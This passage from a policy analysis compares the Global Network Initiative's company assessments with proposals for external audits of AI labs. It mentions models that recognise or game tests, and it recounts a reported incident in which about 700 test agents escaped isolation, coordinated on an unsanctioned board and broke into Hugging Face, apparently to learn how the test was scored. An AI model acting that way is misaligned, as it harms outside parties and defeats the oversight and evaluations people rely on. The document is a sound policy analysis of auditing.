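Posner and Labowitz also thought that GNI was too small for its task. In January 2016 it was trying to assess companies, help them improve and influence governments on an annual budget of under $1 million. They wrote that it struggled to fulfil "its most basic functions" and had failed to win significant long-term support from foundations. They wanted GNI to expand its own staff and rely less on outside firms to examine companies. GNI had 46 participants in June 2016 and has grown a great deal since, so its 2016 budget is a poor guide to its resources today.

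GNI's reliance on company fees is a more lasting problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained that GNI was admitting the telecoms companies as observers at a deep discount to what Google, Microsoft and Yahoo paid, before settling what the telecoms companies would pay later. A body that has to discount its fees to attract members is in a weak position to be strict with them. If GNI expelled a large company, it would lose both income and access to that company. A company that prefers to avoid scrutiny can also leave or never join.

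When other former members of the Industry Dialogue joined GNI, AT&T chose not to. Ranking Digital Rights' *Inadequate disclosure* records a drop in AT&T's governance score, but the decision seems to have had little other effect on the company. GNI has never assessed Apple or Amazon either, and none of the fifteen companies it listed for the 2024/25 cycle is Chinese.

Some civil society groups also stayed away. European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, discussed joining in 2010 and found no support among its members. Its director told Computerworld in 2013 that the association had always doubted GNI's value.

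Human Rights Watch answers that companies in GNI have at least opened themselves to some outside scrutiny, and that users should ask companies outside GNI how they protect human rights. This is a good reason to prefer members to non-members, but it doesn't help the users of a company that ignores the question.

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying multistakeholder initiatives, concluded in its 2020 report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* that they are not effective at holding companies accountable, protecting people from abuses or giving victims a remedy. It found them useful for learning and building trust. The verdict covers 40 initiatives as a group, and GNI is stricter than some of them because it requires independent assessments. But the criticism about remedy fits GNI well, since its rules don't require a company to compensate a user it has harmed.

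In 2017, Baumann-Pauly and colleagues compared GNI with the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in the factories that supply clothing brands and other companies. They looked at who has a say in each body and what each body achieves. GNI's voting rules give outsiders a real say, but its assessors are worse placed than factory inspectors to find out what it achieves. Inspectors can interview the workers whose rights are at stake, while GNI's assessors work from the company's documents and staff. Users usually don't know when a government has secretly read their email, so they can't report it.

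## What carries over to the external review of AI labs

People outside GNI rarely mention it when they discuss how to review AI labs. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, does link the two on its page *GNI Assessments*, but it recommends the assessments as a way to protect privacy and free expression, not as a model for testing AI.

Writers looking for a precedent for the external review of AI labs tend to choose one other than GNI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing in Just Security, uses that board as a starting point, despite its flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an "auditor of auditors" like the one that supervises financial auditors in the US. Few people have argued for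 or against applying lessons from GNI, so any such lesson is mostly an inference from GNI's record.

GNI itself comes closest to making the case for applying its model to AI companies. The *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, launched in October 2025, recommends the GNI Principles to AI companies as one of several frameworks for respecting human rights. It also says companies' AI safety staff should help decide how to respond to government demands. GNI's *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* describes AI as a set of software innovations that build on existing systems, and says governing it well does not require "new epistemological paradigms".

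That position is most convincing for government demands. Chatbot users may reveal more than they would to a search engine, and companies may keep both the conversations and what they infer about the user. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that police without a suspect can now ask a company who typed a particular prompt. The US government did this to identify a ChatGPT user in a child safety case. Abdalla considers that request appropriately limited but warns that the technique could be misused. A GNI assessor could examine such a demand much as they would a demand for email.

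Google, Meta and Microsoft are GNI members. GNI had not assessed OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI by the end of 2025, but this does not rule out their membership, because a company can belong for more than a year before its first independent assessment.

Most proposals for external review of AI labs instead address the risk that models will help people carry out attacks, or will do harmful things that the company never intended.

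### External review in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
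- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

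So the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor might help write the standards and would then have to judge its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing. GNI at least has rules on both points.

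The companies' own proposals differ a lot. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Pielemeier is GNI's executive director, so GNI has a view on this debate.

- Anthropic gives the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including assigning them at random. It also wants a government agency that can block the release of a dangerous model.
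- Google wants annual audits by established audit firms, which would initially check whether a company followed its own stated process.
- OpenAI wants every state law on AI safety to require independent audits.
- Microsoft, in a proposal from 2023, would make outside testing part of a licensing system.
- Meta doesn't mention external audits, although Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord.

Evaluators have published their own demands. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compares four open letters. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems independently. The letter has more than 200 signatories, who want the conditions for credible evaluation to become standard and eventually enforceable. *Trust Needs Evidence*, by researchers at two US think tanks, has 141 signatories, including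 company staff, and calls for shared standards so that evaluations are comparable between countries. Pielemeier observes that few people signed more than one letter and takes this as a sign of poor coordination in the field.

The scheme by Brundage and colleagues is much more detailed. It assigns each audit one of four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much confidence the audit justifies. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and want the leading labs to reach level 2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

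### GNI and the AI proposals compared

| | GNI | White House accord | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Good-faith effort, with improvement over time | Whether the company's controls work | Whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet outside standards |
| Choice of reviewer | Company chooses from an accredited pool | Company hires an auditor | Accredited auditors, with rules against shopping for a lenient one |
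| Who receives the findings | GNI reviewers and board; a summary for the public | Committee of the company's board | Company's board and executives, sometimes regulators; a shorter version for the public |
| Heaviest consequence | Expulsion | None in law | Depends on regulators, insurers and government buyers |

Google's proposed test, like GNI's, would examine conduct and not results. It is stricter in one respect, since an auditor can usually establish whether a company took a step it had promised. But the company would write the process itself and could pass by promising very little, whereas GNI's members have to accept principles that outsiders helped to negotiate. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and compare a lab with regulations and industry best practice, which is closer to what the NYU Stern Center wanted from GNI.

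Anthropic's idea of assigning assessors at random addresses a weakness that GNI never fixed. When a company chooses its own assessor, an assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. GNI could assign assessors at random from its existing pool with few other changes. An AI scheme would first need a large enough pool, because some auditors will have conflicts of interest and others will lack the right expertise.

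The company would still pay its auditor under random assignment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want people to wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm.

GNI's arrangement for judging findings is clearly stronger than the accord's. Two civil society members of a GNI task force can block a favourable finding. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. The committee's members may be independent of management, but they still have a duty to the company, and none of them represents the public.

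An AI lab's auditors would need the documents and interviews that GNI's assessors rely on, as well as access to the lab's models, records of how it trained them and data on how it uses its computing power. A GNI assessment doesn't fit any one level of the Brundage scale, because it looks at the whole organisation, as a level 2 audit should, but depends on the company's own account much as a level 1 audit does.

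AI labs have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the model. But auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises and still tell the public what the audit covered and how confident they are. The headline on GNI's 2014 finding, by contrast, didn't make clear what the finding covered.

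State secrecy may be harder to avoid. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks AI labs to give the US government a month's access to advanced models before release. The framework for these reviews is confidential. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asks the president to release the framework. If officials find a dangerous ability in a model and forbid the company to discuss it, a private auditor could end up in the same position as GNI's assessors, knowing that something was missing but not how much it mattered.

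GNI's experience also suggests that audits need whistleblowers alongside them, since insiders exposed Yahoo's email scanning and Google's Dragonfly. Anthropic and OpenAI both support mandatory whistleblower protection across the industry, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) puts whistleblower protection in the same subtitle as independent verification.

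### Where the analogy breaks

GNI mostly examines decisions that people have already made. An assessor who wants to know how a company handled a demand for a user's email can read the demand and the reply, then question the lawyer who wrote the reply. But a lab's staff may not know what their model will do. Interviews can establish what they believe and how carefully they tested the model, but someone also has to test it as part of the review.

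The results of an AI lab's review go out of date quickly. GNI's interval of two to three years is reasonable for a policy on government demands, but an AI lab may replace its main model several times in that period and change the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Even an unchanged model can become riskier when a company connects it to new tools.

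Speakers at a GNI discussion made a similar point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Yang (2026) reports in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* that an agent's memory creates risks that a single assessment can't capture. One of the participating organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, concludes that companies have to keep checking for risks as long as a system is in use. GNI may be right that AI needs no new theory of governance, but its assessment timetable would have to change.

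A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, or may look for a way to get a high score without doing the task. Employees can mislead an assessor too, but the assessor can compare their answers with emails they wrote months earlier. An evaluator testing a model has to design tests that the model can't easily recognise or game, and GNI's work has given its assessors no practice in that.

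GNI's standard of improvement over time also assumes that a company can make mistakes and learn from them. Such mistakes can already do serious harm to a user like Shi Tao. The standard is even less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first serious mistake might kill a great many people.

These differences don't apply equally to everything a lab does. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They also suggest extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. GNI's procedure could be used for much of the periodic review.

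### A hypothetical GNI-style review of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. The hypothetical exercise below, which neither GNI nor METR has carried out, assumes that OpenAI had accepted safety commitments modelled on the GNI Principles and that an assessor had visited that spring.

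In the process review, the assessor would have asked who approves a test of hacking skills, how the company keeps agents away from the internet and from each other, and who can stop a test that goes wrong. OpenAI's staff could have drafted the answers. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. If the staff believed the agents were isolated, they would have said so in good faith, and their documents would have matched their account. The assessor might well have listed the isolation as a strength.

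EFF's warning about hidden weaknesses applies here too, except that the agents, rather than a government, would be acting without the company's knowledge. A sceptical assessor could have asked for evidence that someone had tried to break the isolation, and GNI's rules allow such a request. Asking for that evidence is probably the most useful thing a process review could have done before the intrusion.

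In a case study afterwards, the assessor could have established different facts: when staff first noticed the intrusion, who decided what to do, how soon they told Hugging Face and whether anyone had ignored an earlier warning. Those facts matter because managers can act on them, and the next assessor would have to check whether they had done so.

A case study based on documents and interviews would probably have missed METR's main findings. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. Nobody at OpenAI could have told an assessor this from memory, so an investigator had to study what the agents did and how they reasoned.

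METR also published within weeks. GNI's public report would have come much later, and might not have named the incident.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If OpenAI had received a favourable determination that spring, its lawyers would surely have cited it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and a finding of good faith based on an untested belief about isolation would be a good example.

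### Does voluntary review lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary review expect it to prepare the ground for law. Simpson and colleagues argue that industry initiatives can use AI companies' expertise, as earlier initiatives did with companies in aviation and nuclear power. The White House accord allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law. GNI's best example of such preparation is Google, which used its existing risk assessments to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. There is also a practical argument that legislators can't usefully require audits until enough people know how to do them.

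Critics reply that voluntary review gives governments an excuse to wait. In ARI's letter to Senate leaders, twenty organisations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want Congress to make audits mandatory and independent.

The recent history of US policy fits the critics' account. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI safety, which the companies intended to follow until regulations on the same issues took effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord, scored zero. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security, but the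 White House had created no way to check. In 2026 it obtained another set of voluntary commitments. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would stick to self-regulation.

This doesn't prove that the voluntary commitments caused the delay. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so his administration might have avoided regulation even without an accord. Members of Congress have also kept drafting bills.

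A legal requirement doesn't guarantee a useful audit either. New York City passed a law in 2021 that required audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

The risk of delay is greatest if a voluntary scheme replaces rules that already exist. ARI and its allies asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards, and Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. Wang and colleagues suggest an easier safeguard, in which companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each part of it. For the September accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.
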